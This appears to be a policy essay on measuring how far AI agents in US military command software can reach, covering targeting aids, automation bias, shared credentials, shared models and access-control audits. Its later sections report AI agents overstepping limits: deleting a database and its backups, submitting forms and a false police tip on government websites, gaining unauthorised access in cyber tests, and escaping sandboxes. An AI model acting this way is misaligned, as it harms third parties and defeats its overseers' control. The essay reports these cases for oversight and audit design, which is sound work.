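The user selects the target in the Pentagon's sense, but chooses from the vision model's detections, which leave out any missile launcher the model missed and include any tractor it mislabelled as a launcher. The ranking narrows the next choice in the same way. Language models can filter the information further. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said they can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

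Putting every step in one interface also reduces the number of people who see a target before a strike. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used MSS to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS cites. Most of those 2,000 were not there to question targets, but some could have spotted a mistake. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute argues that large groups of planners with different expertise check one another, while the reasoning of an AI that replaces them is almost impossible to follow.

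Pentagon policy is of limited help here. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it applies only to weapon systems. It may therefore not cover software that finds and ranks targets for someone else to strike, and Just Security finds it unclear whether the directive covers agents that propose courses of action. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

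The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the guidelines to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version would require ways to intervene in or stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would help an analyst count how often a gate had stopped anything. Liang describes the Senate provisions' path through Congress as uncertain. William Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but worries that restrictions will stay in place after the software has improved.

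### Is a recommendation a form of reach?

There is a reasonable case for leaving recommendations out of the measure, because they change nothing until a person with authority acts on them. Commanders have always relied on advice from staff officers, and nobody says that a lieutenant who writes intelligence summaries has the same reach as the general who reads them. Counting advice as reach might also blur responsibility by encouraging an officer who approved a bad strike to blame the software.

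That case assumes that the person makes an independent decision. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, gives reasons to doubt this. People may act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). They may also show the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

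The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to decide from pictures whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten more with a limit of ten or seven seconds. The cadet gave an answer, received advice that was sometimes wrong, and could then keep or change the answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. In some rounds the cadet received no advice. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

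The main analysis covered the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice. Across all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, a statistical model that took account of age, sex and knowledge of AI predicted rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group. These predicted rates are more useful for judging an approval gate because they estimate how often people adopt the AI's mistakes.

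The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, compared with 45.1 percent for the public. The cadets' figure probably overstates their distrust. Their 516 trials average about 2.2 per cadet, roughly the number of easier rounds in which each would have received any AI advice, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start, and so had no reason to switch, would then count as having rejected correct advice.

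Even with that qualification, the results are evidence against the idea that trained officers simply approve whatever a machine suggests. It is less certain that they carry over to a targeting screen. The cadets had the safeguard of giving their own answer before they saw the AI's, while an MSS user may see the yellow box first. The figures also exclude the harder rounds, in which the picture hid one of the features and nobody could fully check the advice, although officers often have to judge images like that. The experiment could not test errors of omission, so it does not show how often people would notice a launcher that the vision model had missed.

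The adviser's reputation affected the cadets more than whether it was an AI or a human, which made a negligible difference. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. It makes sense to trust a well-tested adviser more, but that trust also lets its mistakes through. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Blast radius measures what happens once a component has failed. Making the AI more reliable can therefore enlarge it, because failures become rarer but people are less likely to catch each one.

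The researchers reply that the fault may lie with the organisation. If standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, even officers without automation bias will pass on its errors. The researchers also point out that rejecting a machine's output can be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. This is a good argument against telling officers to distrust software, but it has less bearing on reach, which concerns how far an error travels when the software is wrong.

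Speed further weakens human approval as a safeguard. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control, as AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Stanley had told the House subcommittee that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", although he also said that synchronising targeting in the Middle East now takes hours. More than 1,000 targets were struck on the first day of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. A single officer approving them all around the clock would have had that long for each, while ten officers working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes.

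Recommendations should therefore count as reach, with the approval gate treated as a filter that lets some errors through. Stanley said that upwards of 13,000 targets were struck in the war. If an AI had recommended each one and been wrong once in a hundred times, 130 recommendations would have been wrong. About 11 of those would have been approved at the cadets' rate and 24 at the public's. The error rate is invented and the pass rates come from a classroom exercise, so these are not estimates of what happened in Iran. But they show why an approval gate should reduce a component's measured reach, but not to zero.

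### The rights that CJADC2 foresees

The planning agent's rights are modest compared with what the Pentagon wants its command systems to do. GAO summarises an October 2024 requirements document for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) that lists 12 functions. The table sorts them by the strongest right an AI component would probably need to carry out each one.

| Right | Functions |
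|---|---|
| Read | Bring together data from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies; monitor whether operations are meeting their objectives |
| Write | Track targets continuously; update estimates of available personnel; integrate plans with higher headquarters; share data with allies; distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement |
| Recommend | Combine the actions of the joint force for decision-makers; generate courses of action and select the best; include allied forces in them |
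| Task | Send mission-type orders to subordinate commanders and partners; give direction to allied forces |

The requirements apply to the systems as a whole and do not assign any function to an AI, and people using the software could perform all of them. But an AI component can act with its user's permissions, so the list shows what it might be able to do if those permissions were broad. Both tasking functions, which the document groups under "force direction" and work with allies, exceed what the planning agent can do. An order sent to another country's forces would also be harder to recall, because a different chain of command would have to cancel it.

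Managing rules of engagement is a form of writing, but it could matter more than either tasking function. These rules set out when and how forces may use weapons, and the authorities stored with them determine whose consent an action needs, so a component that could edit them could change the gates. In the example, suppose that a setting in the air tasking planner requires an officer to approve air plans, and that the agent's account can change it. The agent could switch the setting off and turn its two tasking rights from gated to ungated, although nobody had granted it the power to issue an order.

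## Whose reach is measured: one agent, a platform or a shared model

The counts for the invented headquarters all start from one planning agent. An assessor could instead start from a single task the agent carries out, the platform that hosts it, or the language model it shares with other agents, and each starting point would give a different count.

Adding some detail to the headquarters example shows by how much. The software gives the agent only the logins each task needs. Today's task, updating a fuel estimate, needs the weather and logistics logins. The platform also hosts another supplier's vision model, which labels footage in the drone video system. The special-programme staff, whose network has no link to any other, run their own copy of the planning agent's language model.

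| Unit | What it covers | Systems within reach | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | A single run of the agent, on the fuel estimate | 3: weather, logistics and, through the logistics login, personnel | How little access a task can do with |
| One agent identity | Everything the planning agent's accounts allow, on any task | 9 | Whether to approve the agent's accounts, or suspend them |
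| The platform | Every AI component on it | 10: the nine, plus drone video | What to connect to the platform, and what to cut off after a break-in |
| The shared model | Every agent that runs on the language model | 10: the nine, plus special-programme planning | Which model to buy, test or withdraw |

The platform and the language model each have a reach of ten, but the two sets are not identical. A fault in the language model would not affect the drone video labels, and a break-in on the platform would not reach the special-programme network.

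The sensible unit to measure is whatever would fail together, which depends on the failure. Someone who steals the logins for today's task gains access to three systems, while someone who steals the agent's whole identity gains access to nine. A bad update could affect everything on the platform. A flaw in the language model exists wherever anyone installs the model, including on a network that no intruder could reach.

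### One session or one account

Measuring reach per session makes sense for an engineer who is trimming permissions, or an investigator who wants to know what one bad run touched. It also tends to make an agent look safer than it is, because a session's effects can outlast it. For example, a wrong fuel figure stays in the logistics system after the session ends, and the next session reads it when drafting an air plan. A per-session measure is reliable only where there is no saved memory, no shared files and no records that a later run will consult, and few staff jobs meet those conditions.

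An agent's identity, the account or accounts it acts under, lasts longer. An administrator can approve it, log what it does and suspend it, so it is the natural unit for whoever signs off on access. Most of the graph methods from computer security also start from identities. The unit works as long as taking over one agent's account does not also give control of other agents' accounts.

### One credential behind many agents

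Some commercial software does not meet that condition. Microsoft Entra, a service that organisations use to manage logins, creates agents from templates called blueprints. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), an agent identity has no password or other secret of its own. To act as the agent, software presents the blueprint's secret and names the agent, receives a temporary token, and exchanges it for a second token in the agent's name.

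A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, which is an organisation's own area within Entra. Each identity can hold different permissions and have a user account with a mailbox. An access review could therefore list 250 agents, perhaps all with narrow permissions, even though anyone able to add a secret to the blueprint could act as any of them. If each agent can open four systems, an assessor who measures one agent at a time will report a reach of four, but someone with the blueprint's secret could open up to 1,000 systems, or fewer if the agents share systems.

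Reach can also cross organisations. If a contractor publishes a blueprint and its customers use it to create agents, whoever controls the blueprint at the contractor can act as the customers' agents. Datadog compares this to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which the compromise of an outside application in one tenant led to high privileges in another. A blueprint can also pass permissions down to its agents. These do not appear on the agents' own records, so a count of one agent's permissions can be too low.

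This design prevents an attacker from planting a secret on an individual agent and gives defenders one place to guard. Microsoft also bars agents from its most powerful administrator role, though not from some others, such as the one that runs an organisation's email. Stanley's testimony did not cover how the Pentagon's agents log in, so an assessor would have to ask. If many agents depend on one secret, the assessor should measure how far that secret reaches.

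### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Even when nobody has stolen anything, several agents together can be more dangerous than any one of them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* gives examples from an imaginary company whose resources are arranged as a tree of divisions, departments and teams. The distance between two resources is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both (the whole company has depth 0), and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with sensitivity. Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1, so two highly sensitive resources, one in each department, are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart. Every agent has a limit of 0.50, which covers both its own actions and those of agents it can influence.

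In one case, an agent requests a release and writes the supporting evidence into a queue, where a reviewing agent reads it and decides. Each agent scores 0.21875, less than half the limit, but the paper's rule flags the pair because the requesting agent can influence the decision on its own request. The rule also flags an agent that issues authorisations and can influence the agent whose access they open, who also both score 0.21875. It does not flag two other agents with the same scores, one of which influences the other, because neither approves anything for the other. Since the scores are all the same, the size of each agent's reach cannot explain why the rule treats these pairs differently.

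The headquarters would have this problem if an overworked staff replaced the officer who approves the air plan with a checking agent. The planning agent writes to the track picture, which the checking agent would use to judge the plan. The two agents together could then send out aircraft, though neither could do so by itself. The number of systems within reach would still be nine, so the change would show only in the table of rights, which would no longer list a person's approval.

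The method does not quantify a group's reach, which the paper leaves to future work. It also does not account for timing or conditional approvals, so it may flag a pair that could never act together in practice. A flag is a reason to examine an arrangement, but it is not evidence that the agents are conspiring.

### Counting users and agents on a platform

The platform is the right unit to measure when the threat is a bad software update, a corrupt administrator or a break-in at the company that runs it. For Maven Smart System (MSS), officials most often quote the number of users. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that the platform had over 50,000. Harper reported that in September James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, put the number at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January.

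These figures are hard to reconcile. Stanley also said the number of users quadrupled during the war with Iran. If he meant MSS, it had about 12,500 users before the war, a quarter of Mazol's January figure. One official may have counted account holders and the other only those who used their accounts, or Stanley's fourfold increase may have included the War Data Platform. Neither defined a user. The platform has clearly grown, but these figures are too inconsistent to give a reliable growth rate.

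A user count is also a poor measure of how far an error spreads. Stanley described hundreds of people, not tens of thousands, working on shared material at the same time, and staff planning for the Pacific have little reason to look at a false track over the Gulf. The count is more useful when an assistant borrows its user's login. Its reach then depends on who opens it, so 100,000 users could mean many different radii. An assessor would want the largest, which probably belongs to an administrator or a senior planner.

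The figure of more than 60,000 agents is for a different platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that GenAI.mil's models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Stanley gave as examples agents that search the US Code and agents that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Adding the GenAI.mil agents to the MSS figures would mix targeting software with reference tools.

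That figure also depends on what counts as an agent. In September an unnamed official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil had no API, the kind of interface that lets other software call a model. "I can't build agents," the official said. Yet in July the GenAI.mil task force had been teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. The most likely explanation is that many of the 60,000 are assistants with saved instructions and documents, while the official wanted programs that could work inside an inbox or a database. The simpler assistants have little direct reach, but they can still mislead people, and wrong advice on the law of armed conflict could matter a good deal.

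### One model behind many agents

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several parts that were supposed to fail separately. A typical example is two backup pumps that share a power supply. Thousands of agents can similarly share one language model. If the model misclassifies a certain kind of decoy, or follows a certain form of hidden instruction, every agent that runs on it has the same weakness. Separate permissions limit what each agent can do once it fails, but the agents can still all fail from the same cause.

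Suppose each of ten agents goes seriously wrong on one day in a hundred. If the failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing on the same day would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If a single flaw caused every failure, the chance would be one in a hundred. Engineers often handle the cases in between with a beta factor, the share of a part's failures that affect every copy at once. With a beta factor of a tenth, the chance is about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. These inputs are invented, but even a small share of common failures can account for nearly all of the chance that every agent fails together.

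A shared model weakens the popular safeguard of having one agent check another. If the planning agent and its checker both run on that model, a doctored image that fools one is likely to fool the other.

Google's Gemini was the only model family on the GenAI.mil portal until the end of August 2026, when versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it. The 60,000 agents that Stanley counted in May therefore presumably all depended on Google's models, whatever documents and instructions their builders had given them.

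However, the same model does not behave identically everywhere, because agents have different instructions and tools, and suppliers adapt their models for government customers. For example, a flaw triggered by a picture of a decoy will not affect an agent that fills in travel forms. Counting every system that any copy of a model touches therefore gives an upper limit on the harm from one flaw, often far above the harm that flaw could cause. A buyer still needs this figure before making one supplier responsible for everything.

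### Taking Claude off classified networks

In 2026 the Pentagon unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on this question. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and a Reuters story carried by WDEZ described its model, Claude, as the first the military approved for classified networks. Anthropic then sought terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it must be free to use the software it buys for "all lawful purposes".

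On 27 February, President Trump set a six-month deadline to stop using Anthropic products already embedded in military platforms, PBS reported, while most other agencies had to stop at once. The supply-chain designation followed on 5 March and applied to the company and all its products, according to Fortune (2026). This single decision about a supplier affected every agent that ran on its models, whatever the agent was allowed to do, from summarising documents to helping plan strikes.

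Removing Anthropic's products took much longer than deciding to remove them. In mid-March, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from those in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The six months ran out in late August. By 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, estimated that about 90 percent had moved. He said that all the MSS and Palantir work had finished "months ago" and that he expected the rest to finish by the end of the month. He did not say what the 90 percent measured, so it could be systems, users or volume of work.

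Officials and people in the industry gave different reasons for expecting a model to be hard to replace. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple, but the magazine itself said the hardest part came afterwards, in reworking everything that people had built around the old one. That could explain why MSS, where a single company maintains the software between the model and the user, finished the switch well before some other systems. It also suggests that a list of places where a model runs would understate how much depends on it.

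The episode showed how widely staff relied on one supplier's model and how long they needed to replace it. This dependence overlaps with blast radius but is not the same thing. The episode did not show what a faulty Claude could have altered or whom it could have misled, because the model was working when the Pentagon withdrew it. Even when replacing a model takes months, commanders could switch off a dangerously faulty one far sooner if they were willing to lose the functions built on it in the middle of a war.

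That loss worried the appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited the risk of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. This is a common-cause failure, and any sole supplier whose service could stop would create the same risk. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its options. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal district judge had ruled for the company in August in a separate case, and that 17 former officials asked the appeals court in October to revisit its ruling.

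Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave troops with worse tools. Using several models also changes the blast radius. Suppose any one model has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If every agent uses the same model, there is a 5 percent chance that all of them are exposed. If three suppliers each serve a third of the agents and their flaws are independent, the average share of agents exposed is still 5 percent, because flaws turn up about three times as often and each affects a third as many agents. But the chance that all the agents are exposed in the same year falls to one in 8,000.

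Real models are unlikely to be so independent, because their makers train them on much of the same public text. Staff may not divide evenly among the models either. Michael said that MSS users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. If every targeting cell settles on the fastest model, targeting will again depend on one supplier, even if the Pentagon as a whole has three.

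Congress has also begun to consider oversight at the level of the model. In October, Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described a bipartisan Senate bill that would require new reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors whose models the Pentagon already uses. A contractor can report how its model behaves, but it may not know which accounts the Pentagon gives to the agents built on it. To work out a model's radius, someone would have to match the contractor's reports with the Pentagon's list of agents, their accounts and their rights in each system.

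## When actual access is wider than the permissions on paper

A list of agents and their rights is useful only if the software enforces it. In the hypothetical headquarters, the planning agent has accounts on five systems but can affect nine, and nobody approved its access to the other four. Real networks develop the same gap, usually through small administrative decisions that seemed sensible at the time.

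### How access grows

The simplest cause is a borrowed account. An officer setting up an AI assistant may give it the login of a colleague who already does the job, because requesting access to each system for a new account would take much longer. The assistant can then reach every system the colleague has gained access to over several postings, including ones the colleague no longer uses.

Shared credentials have a similar effect. If the planning agent and the agent that posts to the partner portal use the same password, each can do everything the other can. The logs also record both under one name, so an investigator could not tell which agent had sent something to the allies.

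An agent may also get access from software that acts on its requests. Jarmak warns about services that issue credentials or change access rules. An agent with no right to delete a backup could get an administrator's login from such a service, or ask a less restricted program to delete it. An account that can change permissions effectively has every permission it could give itself.

Common data layers, which hold many systems' data in one place, can widen access much further. While each system keeps its own data, its login page controls who can reach it. Once staff copy the data into a shared store, those login pages don't protect the copy, and someone has to write the access rules again inside the store. Suppose the headquarters copies the records of the 11 systems on its main network into such a layer, leaving out only special-programme planning, and the layer checks only that a user has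 a valid account. On paper, the planning agent would gain one new account, but it could then read records from 11 systems instead of six. If the layer also accepted changes from any account, and the systems took their data back from it, the agent's effective reach could rise from nine to 11.

### The NGC2 prototype

Something close to this happened in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's project to replace its separate battlefield programs with connected software. In July 2025, Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. The prototype linked soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and by September soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado were using it to fire howitzers.

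In an internal memo about the prototype's security on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what." Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the prototype's authorising official, the person who judges whether a system's security risks are acceptable. Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or job. The prototype did not log what users did, so misuse of classified information would have left no trail.

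The prototype also ran third-party applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still had to assess. Those larger counts may be less alarming than the 25 flaws, because unsorted lists like these often contain duplicates and false alarms.

Chiulli concluded that the Army must treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access". A flaw in one application lets an attacker in, any account then gives access to everything, and without logs nobody can see what the attacker is doing. On such a platform, an account's intended permissions don't indicate how much damage its theft could cause. Chiulli also blamed the Army's management of the project. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies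 in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril replied that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development and called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Even if that is true, it does not address the complaint about access, because software with no coding flaws can still show every file to every user if nobody has set access rules.

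Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, defended the review, saying the process was working. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes him as saying that it let his staff help the vendor in "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and put mitigations in place. He then told Stone that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, and that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix.

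Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most informative reply. According to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), he said the company had since switched on features that already existed in Lattice, its software for connecting devices and sharing their data, but were missing from the first prototype. If Luckey is right, the gap was easy to close. But anyone who had judged the prototype by Lattice's feature list would have thought soldiers' accounts had protections that they lacked.

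Luckey also accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo being written at all and said officials should raise such concerns in conversation. A conversation may well get a fault fixed sooner, but it leaves later auditors no record to check the fix against, and without the memo the public would probably never have learned of this gap.

At an Army conference in October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the senior staff officer for Army networks, described attribute-based access control as something the Army still wanted to achieve, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Under this method, software compares a label on each record with facts about the user, such as clearance and unit, before it shows the record, so someone must label the data first. Rey was speaking about Army data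 in general, so his remarks do not contradict Luckey's, but they suggest that switching on a product's existing features was easier than some of the work that remained.

The case is only indirect evidence about AI, because the memo's findings on access concerned human users. Strive Works was the prototype's supplier for AI integration, and an assistant that borrowed a soldier's login would presumably have had the soldier's access to everything, judging by how the accounts worked. Chiulli assessed the prototype within about two months of the contract award, and described what users could do without reporting that anyone had done it. The published findings are clearer about what users could see than about whether they could alter records or send orders, so they are stronger evidence of a possible leak than of a possible false order.

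### From prototype to common data layer

In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division finished a series of exercises with one that included cyber and electronic attacks. Meanwhile, a team led by Lockheed Martin built a different data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The two designs were merged on 22 June. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that Anduril would lead a common data layer for NGC2, using Lattice, Palantir's Foundry software and tools from the company Raft that catalogue and convert data.

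The Army gave no price. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reports that the work falls under a ten-year agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. The Army planned to equip all 11 divisions within five years, although its secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators it should take two or three. In October, the Army awarded Anduril a further contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

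The June award affects AI reach because the Army intends to run data, applications and AI models through Lattice, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. A missing access rule in this common layer could affect every division that uses it, whereas with two separate layers it would have stayed in one division. If someone finds the mistake, the correction could also reach every division, which is the best argument for having one layer.

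Army officials described much stronger controls to reporters in August. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), NGC2 by then combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and isolated it automatically while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Isolating a suspicious program limits its blast radius, though these are the Army's own accounts of its controls.

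Soldiers also gained a single login, because repeatedly typing long passwords in combat gloves inside a moving vehicle was impractical. The Army says layered security controls still run in the background. Those controls now matter more, because a stolen session on one tablet could open every application the soldier is allowed to use.

### Agents that go beyond their task

Excess access does harm only if something uses it. An attacker will look for it, but an agent may also go beyond its task without being attacked.

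The agent that deleted a company's production database needed no further permission to delete the backups too. Jarmak recommends that agents have no credential that can delete or alter recovery material, though an agent may need to see when the last backup succeeded. The only account of the incident comes from the operator, so it is not evidence of how common such accidents are. But anyone can check for the same defect by testing what a credential gives access to.

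Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides more systematic evidence about its Claude models. It describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, or reached data that a website had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had informed every agency concerned. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

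Like the false track on the headquarters map, the police tip was an invented record that an agent put where other people might act on it. The agent submitted the tip through a form on the department's website, so it needed no account. An auditor who counts only logins would therefore miss any system that accepts reports from outside, and military headquarters have many such systems.

More serious incidents happened during cyber-security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, so the description was wrong from the start. In a separate British government test, which deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos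 5 took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). Those actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These tests ask a model to break into systems with its usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the 21 percent is weak evidence of how often an agent that plans air missions would misbehave. Newer models may also be improving. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that in controlled tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less prone to escape from a sandbox, an environment meant to seal a model off from other systems.

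Even if an agent rarely goes outside its sandbox, a busy organisation gives it many chances to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that each run had an independent 1 percent chance of going outside. The chance that at least one of 100 runs would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The rate in ordinary work may be far lower. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found one class of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. Anthropic said the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but the same behaviour could arise in a headquarters, which always has urgent tasks to finish.

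### How an auditor finds the gap

An auditor can compare the permissions exported from the account settings, the results of tests run with the agent's own login, and the activity logs. The table makes this comparison for the planning agent, assuming that an administrator has also given it an account on special-programme planning, though the agent has no route to that system.

| System | Exported permissions | Test with the agent's login | Logs | Explanation |
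|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, imagery archive, track picture, logistics, air tasking planner | Yes | Opens | Regular use | Paper and practice agree |
| Personnel | No | Opens | No use yet | The logistics login also opens it |
| Partner portal | No | Refused | The second agent posts at the planning agent's request | Another agent acts for it |
| Artillery fires | No | Refused | Updates arrive from the planner | An automatic data link |
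| Air defence | No | Refused | Officers' entries match the agent's advice | A human-carried link |
| Special-programme planning | Yes | No connection | No use | A permission without a route |

The exported permissions cover six systems. The agent can't use one of them, but it can affect four systems missing from the export, so it can affect 6 − 1 + 4 = 9 systems, matching the count from the graph. More generally, if P is the set of systems in the exported permissions, T the set that opens in tests, and L the set that the agent affects according to the logs, the hidden access is everything in T or L that is not in P.

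Both tests and logs would be needed. Tests with the agent's login find its access to the personnel system, which the logs miss because the agent has not used it. Logs can expose the portal, the artillery link and the retyped advice, but only if they are detailed enough. The portal's log must record which agent asked for each post, and the air defence log must keep enough text for the auditor to recognise the agent's advice. The NGC2 prototype had no log of user activity to compare. A tester could still have exposed the excess access by logging in as an ordinary soldier and asking for a record that the soldier had no clearance to see.

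Jarmak recommends testing both that forbidden actions fail and that permitted ones work. If the agent attempts a forbidden change with its everyday login, the system that holds the data should refuse it, since the agent's promise not to make the change can't be relied on. A login with temporary extra rights should be able to make the one change that someone approved, but not related, more destructive ones. Permitted actions need testing because permissions can also be too narrow. Jarmak cites a company that found its agents made poor decisions when narrow permissions gave them only partial information, while broad permissions let small mistakes cause great damage. On a live command network, testers would need dummy records or a copy of the system, or the audit could corrupt the map.

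Test results also go out of date. Jarmak advises repeating the tests after any change to a role, a tool or the arrangements under which one program acts for another. NGC2 has dozens of applications and continuous updates, which implies that tests should run automatically with each release. Results from an annual inspection would apply to software that soldiers no longer use.

A log search can miss incidents if it covers only the systems an agent is believed to reach. When Anthropic looked for incidents like the four described above, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a group of runs that also had access, including one that contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found that incident only after identifying the missing group in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts,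 had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as serious. An auditor of a command network should likewise search the logs of systems that the agent supposedly cannot reach.

The auditor also needs to know why each permission exists. The DoD Inspector General once found that sites holding technical information about US missile defence did not consistently require a written reason before granting or raising users' access. The weaknesses persisted because officials did not consistently check that their security controls worked. Without a written reason, an auditor who finds that a planning agent can open personnel files cannot tell whether anyone intended it, and staff may hesitate to remove access that a forgotten task might need.

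## Combining the counts into one measure

This kind of audit gives the headquarters a corrected list of the systems its planning agent can affect and the agent's rights in each. A commander choosing between two designs will want a summary, but any summary leaves something out, so it matters exactly what each figure measures.

### Three summaries of one list

An assessor can give each reachable system i two numbers. The consequence weight wᵢ rates how much harm would follow if the agent misused its rights there. The probability pᵢ is the chance that a harmful action there would take effect before anyone or anything stopped it. Three summaries follow:

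- The worst case is Σ wᵢ, the total harm if every harmful action succeeds.
- The expected harm is Σ pᵢwᵢ, the average harm once the gates and the staff have caught what they can.
- The largest single consequence is the highest wᵢ, the worst the agent could do in any one system.

| System | w | p | p × w | p × w if approvals become routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Imagery archive | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
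| Personnel | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
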